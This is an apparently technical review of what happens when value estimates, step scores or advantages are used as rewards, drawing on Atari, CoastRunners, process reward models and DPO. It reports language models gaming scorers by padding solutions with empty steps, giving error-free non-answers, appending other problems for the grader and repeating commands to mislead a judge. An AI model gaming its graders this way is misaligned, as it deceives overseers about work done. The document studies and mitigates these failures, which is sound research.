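In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the game score. They learned a reward from comparisons between 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and used expert demonstrations to get the agents started. In most runs, a program labeled the clips according to the game score. Labeling continued during training, so the learned reward kept changing along with the agent.

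Ibarz and colleagues examined the learned rewards by freezing the reward model from a successful run and training a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent's learned reward rose while its game score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues describe two of these failures. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to get past a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

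Both agents lingered in a promising position, as the derivation predicts, but human expectations of later points probably did not cause this. Ibarz and colleagues froze the model from the best of several runs, and only one run per game used human labels, so the frozen models most likely came from runs that used the program's labels. Those labels reflected only the points scored within a clip.

Ibarz and colleagues instead attribute the problem to imprecise timing. A comparison between two clips doesn't show which moment earned the points, so the learned reward can credit the moments just before. In some runs they also added automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones, which could credit places the expert only passed through. They found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, because new labels could otherwise correct the model. More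 labels would not have helped if the labels had reflected value, so the ladder and the window look more like estimation errors that happened to resemble a value.

The runs with human labels come closer to actually using a value estimate as a reward. The researchers told the contractors who labeled the clips to judge only the outcome visible in each one. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors favored hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, but the agent was rewarded for it even when it lost points as a result. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive behavior.

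The circling bicycle comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Its hand-written reward counted increases in progress and ignored decreases, so staying in one position earned nothing, but riding in a circle earned reward on every lap.

The boat case comes from the game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along a race course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the researchers assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

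DeepMind (2020) classifies the target points in the boat case as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The case supports the broader claim that repeatedly rewarding a means can displace the end, but it provides little evidence about value estimates in particular, because the points were not forecasts of finishing. None of the four cases used an accurate value function as a reward, so the evidence for that fault remains mathematical.

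### Does rewarding progress only speed up learning?

Designers have a good reason to reward progress. An agent rewarded only at the end may never reach the end by chance, and so may never learn. One could therefore expect rewards for progress to guide the agent along the route a person would take, without changing where it ends up.

This is often true early in training. In the Start, Door and Goal example, an agent that collects the value of its state and an agent that collects the true reward both learn to walk to Door. Their behavior differs only after they arrive, so faster early learning is weak evidence that the agent will finish. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human labels beat the program's labels only in Beamrider, probably because people were rewarding progress there, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

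The argument is much stronger when designers reward changes in progress. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) covers many models that learn to estimate how far a robot has progressed through a task, and their estimates can serve as rewards. *Event2Reward* (2026) freezes its progress model before training the robot and adds the discounted change in estimated progress to the environment's reward. By the shaping theorem, an inaccurate progress estimate can then slow learning but cannot change which behavior is best, as long as the estimate is treated as zero when the episode ends.

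*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, uses two methods to avoid rewarding the robot for waiting. An installed bulb stays in place, so a reward for it at every step would reward the robot for waiting until the episode ends. The benchmark therefore rewards changes in the robot's progress. In a separate climbing task, it rewards the robot only for exceeding its greatest height so far in the episode, so climbing down and back up earns nothing extra.

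*Tev* (2026) deliberately gives up part of the shaping guarantee. It rewards changes in progress but lets failed attempts keep the reward for their progress when they end, so that training can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Progress reaches 1 only when an automatic check accepts the result, so any successful attempt scores higher than any failed one.

Despite that ordering, an agent that maximizes its average score may stop before completing the task. Suppose it can stop at a progress level of 0.9, or take a risk that completes the task half the time, for a score of 1, and otherwise leaves progress at 0.2. The risk averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is less than 0.9, so the agent stops.

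## Why do language models pad their reasoning when step scores are added up?

Process reward models usually give each step a score between 0 and 1, so when reinforcement learning adds the scores up, a language model can raise its total reward by writing more steps. Five useful steps that score 0.95 each total 4.75, while twenty empty steps that score 0.9 each total 18.

Every score in this example could be accurate. If each one is the probability that a step is correct, their sum is the expected number of correct steps. A solution with more correct steps is longer, but it isn't necessarily better.

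### What step scores estimate

Developers train process reward models to predict one of two things. The first is whether a step is correct. *VersaPRM* (2025) counts a step as correct if it is logical and follows from the previous steps. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset, people checked the steps one by one. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, give the usual training loss for a step with score r and label y, where y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one:

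loss = −y ln r − (1 − y) ln(1 − r)

The average loss is lowest when r equals the share of such steps that are correct, which makes the score a probability.

The second target is the chance that the solution so far will end in the right answer. This is a Q-value, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discounting. Human labels are expensive, so developers often estimate it by having a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and counting the successes.

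The two targets can differ widely. A correct step may fail to lead to a solution, and a step with a small mistake may still lead to one if a strong model notices the mistake later.

Gao and colleagues used a third definition for their labels. They had Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba, finish each partial solution eight times and labeled the step correct if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁸. This is 0.57 for q = 0.1 and 0.94 for q = 0.3, so a step can get a high score even when most attempts from it fail.

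### What summing does in training

Gao and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on questions from the MathInstruct collection. They tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The first row below shows the model before training. Training for all the other rows included a reward for correct final answers.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
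|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.16 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

Adding up step scores left the model less than half as accurate as before training. This comparison uses accuracy after the first of five passes over the training data, because accuracy dropped significantly in later passes. Solutions also became much longer, with many more steps. Standardizing the step scores only delayed the damage. Accuracy was 29.66 percent after two passes and 12.36 percent after five. The learned score for the whole solution did no harm. It was also an estimate, but the model received it only once per solution.

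The padded solution that scored 146.42 answered a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. Its first steps, such as "Establish formula", were plausible and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. No step can score more than 1, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps. A correct answer is worth 1 in the basic formula, and the full training runs multiplied this by 5. Even then, 42 steps that score 0.12 each are worth more than a correct answer.

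To confirm the cause, the researchers edited a correct solution. They appended empty steps such as "Step done" to one copy and repeated a middle step in another, and both edits raised the total score far above the original's. A length penalty did not solve the problem. Dividing the total by the number of steps also failed once they repeated the last sentence enough times.

With these labels, a perfect scorer would probably have rewarded padding more. At least one of eight attempts to continue from a correct answer would almost certainly succeed, so a "ready" step would score nearly 1 instead of 0.12.

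### Clip and Delta

Clip and Delta, the two fixes in the table, both limit how much a solution can earn from its step scores. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score s and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(s − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a "ready" step that scores 0.12 earns −0.78. Adding more steps can never bring the total above 0. But a model that writes nothing also gets 0, so Clip relies on the reward for correct answers to make the model solve the problem.

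*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses a similar penalty for agents that run commands on a computer. Part of their reward comes from a language model that judges whether they followed a good procedure, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting. An agent can mislead this judge by running the same test command several times. The penalty gives −1 to steps that match a known pattern, such as consecutive repetition, and 0 to all others, so the agent cannot earn anything by adding steps.

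Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution of K steps with scores s₁ to s_K, step k earns sₖ − sₖ₊₁. The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which earns its full score, and the last, which earns 0. The total is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_K−2 − s_K−1) + s_K−1 = s₁

Only the first step's score and the reward for a correct answer remain. The twenty empty steps now earn 0.9 and the five useful ones earn 0.95.

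Potential-based shaping also makes intermediate terms cancel. Without discounting, it adds the next state's potential and subtracts the current one's, so Delta resembles shaping with the negative of the score as the potential. But after the cancellation, shaping leaves the potential of the starting state, which the model cannot influence, while Delta leaves the score of a step the model wrote. Delta therefore lacks shaping's guarantee that the best behavior stays the same, and a model could give up a little accuracy for a higher-scoring first step.

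Most of Delta's effect on training also doesn't show up in its total. PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onward, which under Delta add up to sₖ plus the reward for a correct answer. The matching deduction of sₖ falls on the previous step, so step k keeps credit for its own score but gets none for the scores of later steps. As far as step scores are concerned, training with Delta is therefore close to choosing each step for its own score alone, which gives the model no incentive to add steps.

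The fixes prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Gao and colleagues tested six models, comparing Clip and Delta combined with rewarding only correct answers. The combination's accuracy on MATH ranged from 0.42 percentage points lower to 0.86 points higher.

### Taking the minimum

A chain of reasoning with one wrong step is usually wrong, however good its other steps are. *Stop Summation* therefore replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum, in a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. To do this with an ordinary training program, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight before adding:

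weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1 and scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted scores are about 0.001, 0.199 and 0.002, which add up to 0.202.

The experiments used about 8,000 problems from MATH and a scorer trained on PRM800K. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started with an average accuracy of 39.5 percent across five benchmarks. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and accuracy was around 30 percent by step 80. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, accuracy reached 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent when the only reward was for correct answers. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems raised the minimum's result to 53.3 percent. These results for the minimum come from each run's best saved model, so they don't show what happened later in training.

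One training example shows why summing the step scores failed. The solution had three planning steps followed by six solving steps, some of them wrong. Summing made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solving steps less likely, so the model was learning to plan without solving. Using the minimum score instead made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first mistake.

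When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. This removes the reward for padding, but training still produced two kinds of extremely short answer.

In some runs, the model wrote its entire solution as a single step by avoiding the blank lines that separate steps. It did this because the algorithm subtracted a baseline at every step. The baseline is an average, subtracted so that only better-than-usual results count as good. If two solutions each total 0.5 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a one-step solution is left with 0.4 and a ten-step solution with −0.5. The same thing happens whenever a negative constant is added to every reward and the agent controls the length of the episode. Subtracting the baseline once from the total fixes the problem, but a perfect scorer would not.

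The other kind of answer had no solution steps. After about 270 training steps with no reward for correct answers, the model began to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. *Stop Summation* attributes this to the scorer scoring each step using only the text up to that point, so the score cannot reflect that nothing follows.

A more accurate scorer would not by itself prevent empty replies such as "Thank you". The reply contains no mathematical error, so a scorer that judged correctness perfectly would rate it highly. A scorer that perfectly predicted success might also rate it highly if it treated the text as the start of an unfinished solution, since a model can write "Thank you" and then solve the problem. The predicted chance of success would drop to 0 only if the scorer's input showed that the answer had ended. Rewarding correct answers on some of the problems prevented these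 empty replies.

Even that combination failed when the researchers doubled the step rewards. Long, repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from solutions with repeated text didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

### Rewarding progress

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a step's reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of success, which is called its advantage. A Q-value instead measures the chance of success after the step, which also depends on how good the solution was before it. For example, a step that lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 has a higher Q-value than one that raises it from 0.25 to 0.45. The second step has the higher advantage, +0.20 compared with −0.05.

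The difference matters in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only those with the highest scores. Ranking by Q-value can keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one. Summing Q-values in reinforcement learning would also let the model increase its reward by adding steps that make no progress once it reaches a promising point.

The chance of success also depends on the model that finishes the solution, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover. If the prover is the model in training, its advantages add nothing, because reinforcement learning already compares each step with the model's usual behavior. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so neither helps distinguish good steps from bad ones.

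One way to get a suitable prover is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. Suppose a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's advantage is 0.25 instead of 0.10. With K = 32, the chance rises only from 0.966 to 0.999, so the advantage is about 0.03. In the search experiments, K = 4 worked best.

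When the researchers used the prover's Q-values as step rewards instead, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it rephrased the question and wrote down the right formula, but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. Rephrasing doesn't help solve the problem, so its advantage is about 0. But its Q-value is high because a capable prover is still likely to succeed afterward.

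Setlur and colleagues point out that Q-values and advantages are equivalent as rewards in an idealized version of their training. Their method credits each step only with its own process reward, so a step is compared only with other steps the model could have written at the same point. The Q-value exceeds the advantage by the same amount for all of these steps. The model would therefore learn the same behavior from either reward if training could compare every possible step. In practice, training samples only a few steps, and a large positive reward makes whichever ones it happened to sample more likely. The failure therefore comes from limited sampling and can occur even when the Q-values are perfectly accurate.

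Advantages under a separate prover worked much better. Setlur and colleagues trained 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model, on MATH. Compared with rewarding only the outcome, adding these advantages raised accuracy by more than 7 percent and made training about six times as sample-efficient. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, even though the 9-billion-parameter model was stronger.

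These gains depend on finding a suitable prover. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested their own implementation on a graph path-finding task that their 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved at the start. They built provers from models that solved about 65 and 85 percent of the problems. About half or more of the steps then had nonzero advantages, but the trained model still solved nothing, and its answers often turned into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the provers were too different from the model. Adding easier graphs to the training data worked without step rewards.

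### Matching the combination to the score

How to combine step scores depends on what they measure. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) applies this rule to two families of process reward models. It uses the last score for Skywork's models, which estimate the chance of success, and the minimum score for a Qwen model that locates the first error. The same reasoning extends to products and sums.

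| What the step score measures | Combination that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the solution so far will succeed | Last score | It already accounts for the earlier steps |
| Chance that a step is correct if all earlier steps are | Product | It gives the chance that every step is correct |
| Whether a step contains an error | Minimum | One error can ruin the solution |
| Change in the chance of success | Sum | The changes add up to the overall change |

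If each step's score is the chance that the solution will eventually succeed, multiplying the scores counts the same doubt many times. If that chance is 0.5 after each of ten steps, the product is about 0.001, even though the solution still has a 0.5 chance of success.

If each score is treated as the chance that its step is correct, the scores multiply to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, for the twenty empty steps and 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, for the five useful ones. Bista turns this product into a sum that reinforcement learning can use by making each step's reward the logarithm of its probability of being correct. The totals are then −2.1 for the empty steps and −0.26 for the useful ones, so the useful steps score higher. But no reward is positive, so the model scores best by writing as few steps as possible.

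Averaging the step scores instead of adding them doesn't prevent padding, because a model can raise the average by changing how it divides its work. A solution with one wrong step out of five averages 0.8. If the model splits the four correct steps into nineteen smaller ones, the average rises to 0.95. This would work even with a perfect judge, because the smaller steps are correct. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this splitting in training when the average made up 40 percent of the step-based reward. When training instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step to avoid the division.

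A similar problem arises when models write critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) first rewarded a model for the share of points in human critiques that its own critiques covered. An extra critique can never reduce this share, and the model learned to write far too many. The paper then switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant critiques, but after longer training the model began repeating identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its final judgments fell.

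The evidence that the rule matters is weaker when a scorer is used only to choose among finished answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares ways of picking the best of eight solutions. For Math-Shepherd, a scorer trained on automatic estimates of success, the rule is to use the last score, but on three Chinese benchmarks the product of the step scores did better, averaging 80.4 percent against 78.3. For Skywork's larger model, the last score was only slightly ahead, with 80.6 percent against 80.2. A poor rule may do little harm here because the scorer can choose only from existing solutions, whereas a model in training can learn to write solutions that exploit the rule.

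### What would a perfect scorer prevent?

Tiwari and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model twice, each time against a different scorer and with no reward for correct answers. The problems came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high school contest. Both runs ended with high rewards and almost no correct answers, but for different reasons.

With Skywork's smaller scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. A perfect forecast of success, made after the final step, would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward would then equal the accuracy, so it could not have exceeded 0.04. Nearly all of the reward was therefore estimation error. Part of that error came from style. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, but the average fell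 to 0.472 after a language model rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics, a loss of 43 percent of the gain.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The model answered every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a perfect error detector would also give it 1. Taking the minimum was the right way to combine this scorer's outputs, but an answer can be free of errors without solving the problem.

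The Qwen scorer had nevertheless resisted a direct attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the best string raised the average score given by Skywork's smaller model from 0.305 to 0.924. For Skywork's larger model, the score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and for Qwen it fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Such attacks test for estimation errors, so a scorer can withstand them and still be the wrong thing to maximize.

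Other failures would disappear with a perfect scorer. *ScalePRM* describes models that appended a different problem to their answer. The scorer graded the appended problem instead and gave a perfect score, although the model had failed the actual task.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that its method, which ties each step's reward closely to the final result, also helps. The method remained stable, whereas under two earlier kinds of process reward, rewards rose quickly while answers became repetitive and accuracy fell.

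A falling success rate doesn't by itself show that the optimizer had the wrong kind of score. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The process reward model estimated Q-values from 10,000 recorded games. After the first 400 training steps, the success rate fell from 82 to 70 percent while the process score kept rising.

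This training used Q-values for their intended purpose, comparing possible actions within a single turn, and did not add them up. An agent that always takes the action with the highest exact Q-value does at least as well as the policy that the values describe. The drop therefore points to estimation error, which probably grew as the agent moved away from the behavior in the recorded games. Scores from several scorers trained on different parts of the data also kept rising, so comparing them gave no warning. Collecting new games and retraining the scorer did help, and over three rounds the success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9 to 88.1 percent.

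## What happens when an advantage is used as a reward?

Unlike a sum of values, which misleads an agent, a sum of exact optimal advantages leaves the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues proved that this holds whatever discount factor the agent uses.

The proof relies on one fact, which is that in every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and no action has a positive one:

- No reward is above 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0.
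- An agent that always takes a best action collects 0 at every step, so a total of 0 is available from every state.
- The value of every state under the new reward is therefore 0.
- The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, or A*(s, a) + γ × 0 = A*(s, a), where A* is the optimal advantage.

The action with the highest Q-value under the new reward is therefore the one with the highest advantage, which was already the best action in the original task. The agent's discount factor makes no difference because it only multiplies 0.

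With ordinary rewards, the best action often depends on the discount factor. Suppose Start has an exit that ends the episode with a reward of 9.5. With γ = 0.9, the exit beats walking to Goal, which returns 9. With γ = 0.99, walking returns 9.9 and beats the exit. If a designer computes the advantages with γ = 0.9, the exit gets 0 and going forward gets −0.5. An agent that maximizes these advantages takes the exit whatever its own discount factor is, because the advantages already include the discounting at γ = 0.9.

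The scores also make reinforcement learning unnecessary, since an agent can pick the highest-scoring action in each state. In 100 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error. The agents learned faster from an advantage, whether exact or learned, than from the true reward. Agents that picked the action with the highest learned advantage, with no further training, did better still.

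### How a constant breaks the result

A learned advantage is seldom exactly 0 for the best action in every state. Suppose it equals the true advantage plus a constant c. Using it as a reward then adds c times the discounted number of steps to the return, as adding c to any reward would, so a positive c favors long episodes.

At Door, with γ = 0.9, going forward has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of −1. Suppose the reward is the advantage plus a constant c = 1.2. Going forward then earns 1.2 and ends the episode, while staying earns 0.2 per step. An agent that stays forever collects a discounted total of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0, which is more than 1.2, so reinforcement learning teaches the agent to stay. An agent that just picks the highest-scoring action still goes forward, because 1.2 is more than 0.2.

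Staying becomes better than finishing once c exceeds 10/9, the same threshold as for a constant added to the original reward. For other discount factors γ, the threshold is 10(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.10, so a smaller error is enough to stop an agent from finishing when later rewards have more weight.

An agent rewarded with the value of its state prefers to wait at Door, but an agent rewarded with an inflated advantage can do equally well by waiting at Start. With c = 1.2, an agent that begins at Start collects 3.0 whether it stays there forever or walks to Door and stays at Door. Walking through to Goal earns less, 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.28.

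Scores learned from human comparisons are especially prone to this error, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length. The error can also differ from state to state. Knox and colleagues show that the highest score in each state is what matters. If it is 0 in every state, using the learned advantage as a reward leads to the same behavior as picking the highest-scoring action. That behavior may still be poor if the scores rank some actions wrongly.

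Knox and colleagues checked this in 90 grid worlds by subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state, and the two methods performed identically. They still advise against the correction, because a designer who is sure the scores are advantages can pick the highest one directly. If the scores are really rewards, subtracting a different number in each state can change which policies are best.

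### When do the two methods differ?

Running the same 90 grid worlds without the correction shows how often the substitution matters. A program generated the preferences in place of people, applying the researchers' favored model of preference to precisely calculated advantages. The worlds were at most five cells by two. In 60 of them the best policy ended the episode, and in the other 30 it kept going forever. Knox and colleagues varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the compared stretches (one or two moves) and whether the preferences contained noise, for a total of 1,080 runs.

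They predicted the differences from loops, which are stretches of behavior that begin and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total score, an agent that adds up scores without discounting can raise its total without limit by repeating that loop, so it avoids ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, continuing forever would lower the agent's total without limit, so it ends the episode. The agent should therefore do badly when this bias toward continuing or ending conflicts with the true best policy, and at least as well as the picker when the two agree.

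The two methods performed equally in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs in which they differed, 73 matched the prediction. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. The paper's table summarizing the prediction swaps the winning methods, which contradicts the paper's reasoning and is probably a labeling mistake.

The high number of ties is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about larger tasks. Knox and colleagues could not explain what makes the best loop's total positive or negative in a learned score, so a designer can't rely on the sign being harmless.

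They found a partial remedy: letting the compared stretches continue past the end of the episode. Waiting in the absorbing state has a fixed score of 0, so the constant no longer cancels. For example, suppose one stretch goes forward from Door and then waits for two steps, while the other stays at Door for three steps. The true advantages total 0 and −3. If every score before the end is too high by c, the totals become c and −3 + 3c, and the gap shrinks from 3 to 3 − 2c. The error now changes the predicted preferences, so training can correct it.

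In 30 larger grid worlds, including such stretches moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. The published paper contradicts itself on which method benefited. According to the text, the stretches greatly helped the agent that used advantages as rewards and barely affected the picker, but a figure caption reports a significant gain for the picker and almost none for the other agent.

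The text is almost certainly right, because a constant cannot change the picker's choices. The preprint's appendix also describes poor performance without these stretches only for the agent that used advantages as rewards, and Knox and colleagues' conference poster lists the stretches as a remedy for "catastrophically poor" performance in that case. If the caption's only error was swapping the two names, the gain was significant for every training set larger than 300 preferences.

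### One turn at a time

Developers of chat models such as InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Llama 2 trained a score on comparisons between single responses to the same conversation so far. They then trained the model to maximize the score of its next response, ignoring the scores of later ones. This amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to 0.

Knox and colleagues find a discount factor of γ = 0 hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards are meant to accumulate over a whole task. With γ = 0, a model would give a pleasing answer even if it left the user stuck two turns later. The comparisons don't help a developer choose a better γ, since a reward learned from single responses is the same whatever γ the raters had in mind.

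If the score is an advantage, the same procedure makes sense. An advantage already accounts for later turns, so the best policy is to give the highest-scoring response each time. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest that these developers were learning an advantage and unintentionally using it correctly. Whether that is true depends on what people's judgments express.

Developers often train the model with reinforcement learning over the tokens of each response. This doesn't affect the argument, because the response is scored only once, after the last token. The token-level training is only a way of finding one high-scoring response.

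Problems would arise if a developer summed the same score over a conversation to train the model for the long term. Suppose a support assistant can solve a user's problem at once, with an advantage of 0, or ask an unnecessary question, with an advantage of −0.5. If the learned score is too high by 2 on every turn, solving the problem at once earns 2, while asking four unnecessary questions first earns 4 × 1.5 + 2 = 8.

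A constant of −2 has the opposite effect. If a user needs three good replies, giving them earns a total of −6. A curt reply that has an advantage of −3 and makes the user leave earns −5, which is a higher total. In both cases, a model that picks the highest-scoring reply on each turn behaves well.

Conversations allow a further error that need not arise with equal-length comparisons in a grid world. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding any number to the scores of all responses to that prompt would fit their choices equally well, and the number can differ between prompts. A model rewarded with the sum of its scores over a conversation can then gain by steering users toward messages whose answers all happen to score high. Knox and colleagues ran no experiment on summed conversation scores, so only the derivation supports this prediction.

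Training for long-term outcomes needs a reward that can be meaningfully added up over time. One could learn such a reward by assuming that raters compare advantages and searching for the reward that would produce those advantages. The known method has to recalculate the optimal advantage every time the candidate reward changes, and Knox and colleagues regard doing this for language models as an open research problem.

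### Is the implicit reward in DPO a reward?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Users still compute a score, called the implicit reward, from the trained model. Researchers have described it as a reward, a Q-value and an advantage.

DPO starts from the usual RLHF objective, which adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The weight of the penalty is β. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x, y), the best policy under this objective is

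π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels, leaving β ln(π/π_ref), the implicit reward. DPO can therefore adjust π directly until the implicit reward predicts people's choices. This reward is positive if training has made an answer more likely than it was under the reference model.

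The canceled term is the prompt's value, which is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve on that prompt after subtracting the penalty. The implicit reward is therefore the reward minus this value, which makes it an advantage.

The difference matters when someone compares answers to different prompts. Suppose β = 1 and each of two prompts has two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model. The rewards are 5 and 4 for the first prompt and 1 and 0 for the second. The first prompt's value is ln(0.5e⁵ + 0.5e⁴), or about 4.62, and the second's is about 0.62. Subtracting these values from the rewards gives implicit rewards of about 0.38 and −0.62 for both prompts. So an answer with a reward of 1 scores higher than an answer with a reward of 4, even though DPO has perfectly learned every comparison between answers to the same prompt.

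Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the analysis to single tokens. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. Under the same kind of penalty, this is exactly how the best policy follows from Q-values. The different names for DPO's score therefore partly reflect different numbers that one can read from the same model:

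| Number read from the model | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Logit of a token | Q-value, up to a constant that can differ at each position |
| β times a token's log-probability | Advantage, if the reward includes the reference model's part of the penalty |
| β ln(π/π_ref) for one token | Reward plus the change in value |
| β ln(π/π_ref) for a whole answer | Total reward minus the prompt's value |

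The third row is the reward after potential-based shaping with the value as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues also call this shaped reward the optimal advantage. When you add up these token scores, all the values cancel except the prompt's. DPO can therefore represent any token-level reward, up to shaping, without changing any predicted preference between complete answers to the same prompt.

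When people choose between two finished answers to the same prompt, and the conversation ends there, we can't tell from their choices whether they compare rewards or advantages. Knox and colleagues point out that the two models of preference agree whenever both stretches of behavior start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise proves that the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to the advantage-based model at the level of tokens. The two models differ for unfinished answers and for conversations that continue after the answer.

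They can also differ when someone gives the implicit reward to another optimizer. The earlier proof still holds if that optimizer keeps the same reference model and β. The value of every state is then β ln of the sum of π_ref e^(score/β) over all tokens. Each term in the sum equals π, so the sum is 1 and the value is 0.

Without the penalty, the guarantee no longer holds. The average token score under the trained model π is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π_ref, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. Each additional token therefore adds a positive amount on average wherever training has changed the model's behavior, so the model could raise its total score by writing longer answers even if every score were exact.

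The average score over the reference model's choices, by contrast, is never positive. It starts at 0, when the two models are identical, and must fall as they diverge. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the scores of preferred answers often decline during DPO training. If the reference model has already learned to imitate the preferred answers, their average score has to fall. Someone who mistook the score for an ordinary reward would conclude that training was making good answers worse.

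Reading DPO's score token by token has weaker experimental support than mathematical support. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job interview and altered the salary and the level of the position. The token scores changed clearly at both errors and little elsewhere. This shows that a score trained on whole answers can be used to locate a mistake, but the evidence is a qualitative example.

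Rafailov and colleagues also tested a search that keeps several partial answers and extends the most likely ones. In theory, searching for the most likely answer from an exact DPO model is the same as searching with the reward and the value function. Keeping five partial answers raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries by 10 to 15 percent. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, which they attribute to over-optimizing an imperfect score.

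*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) objects that DPO's training compares only complete answers and doesn't model preferences between partial ones. This would not matter if every possible answer had an exact score, because the probabilities of all complete answers determine the probability of each next token. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so much of a token's score depends on how the model generalizes.

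### Learning the advantage directly

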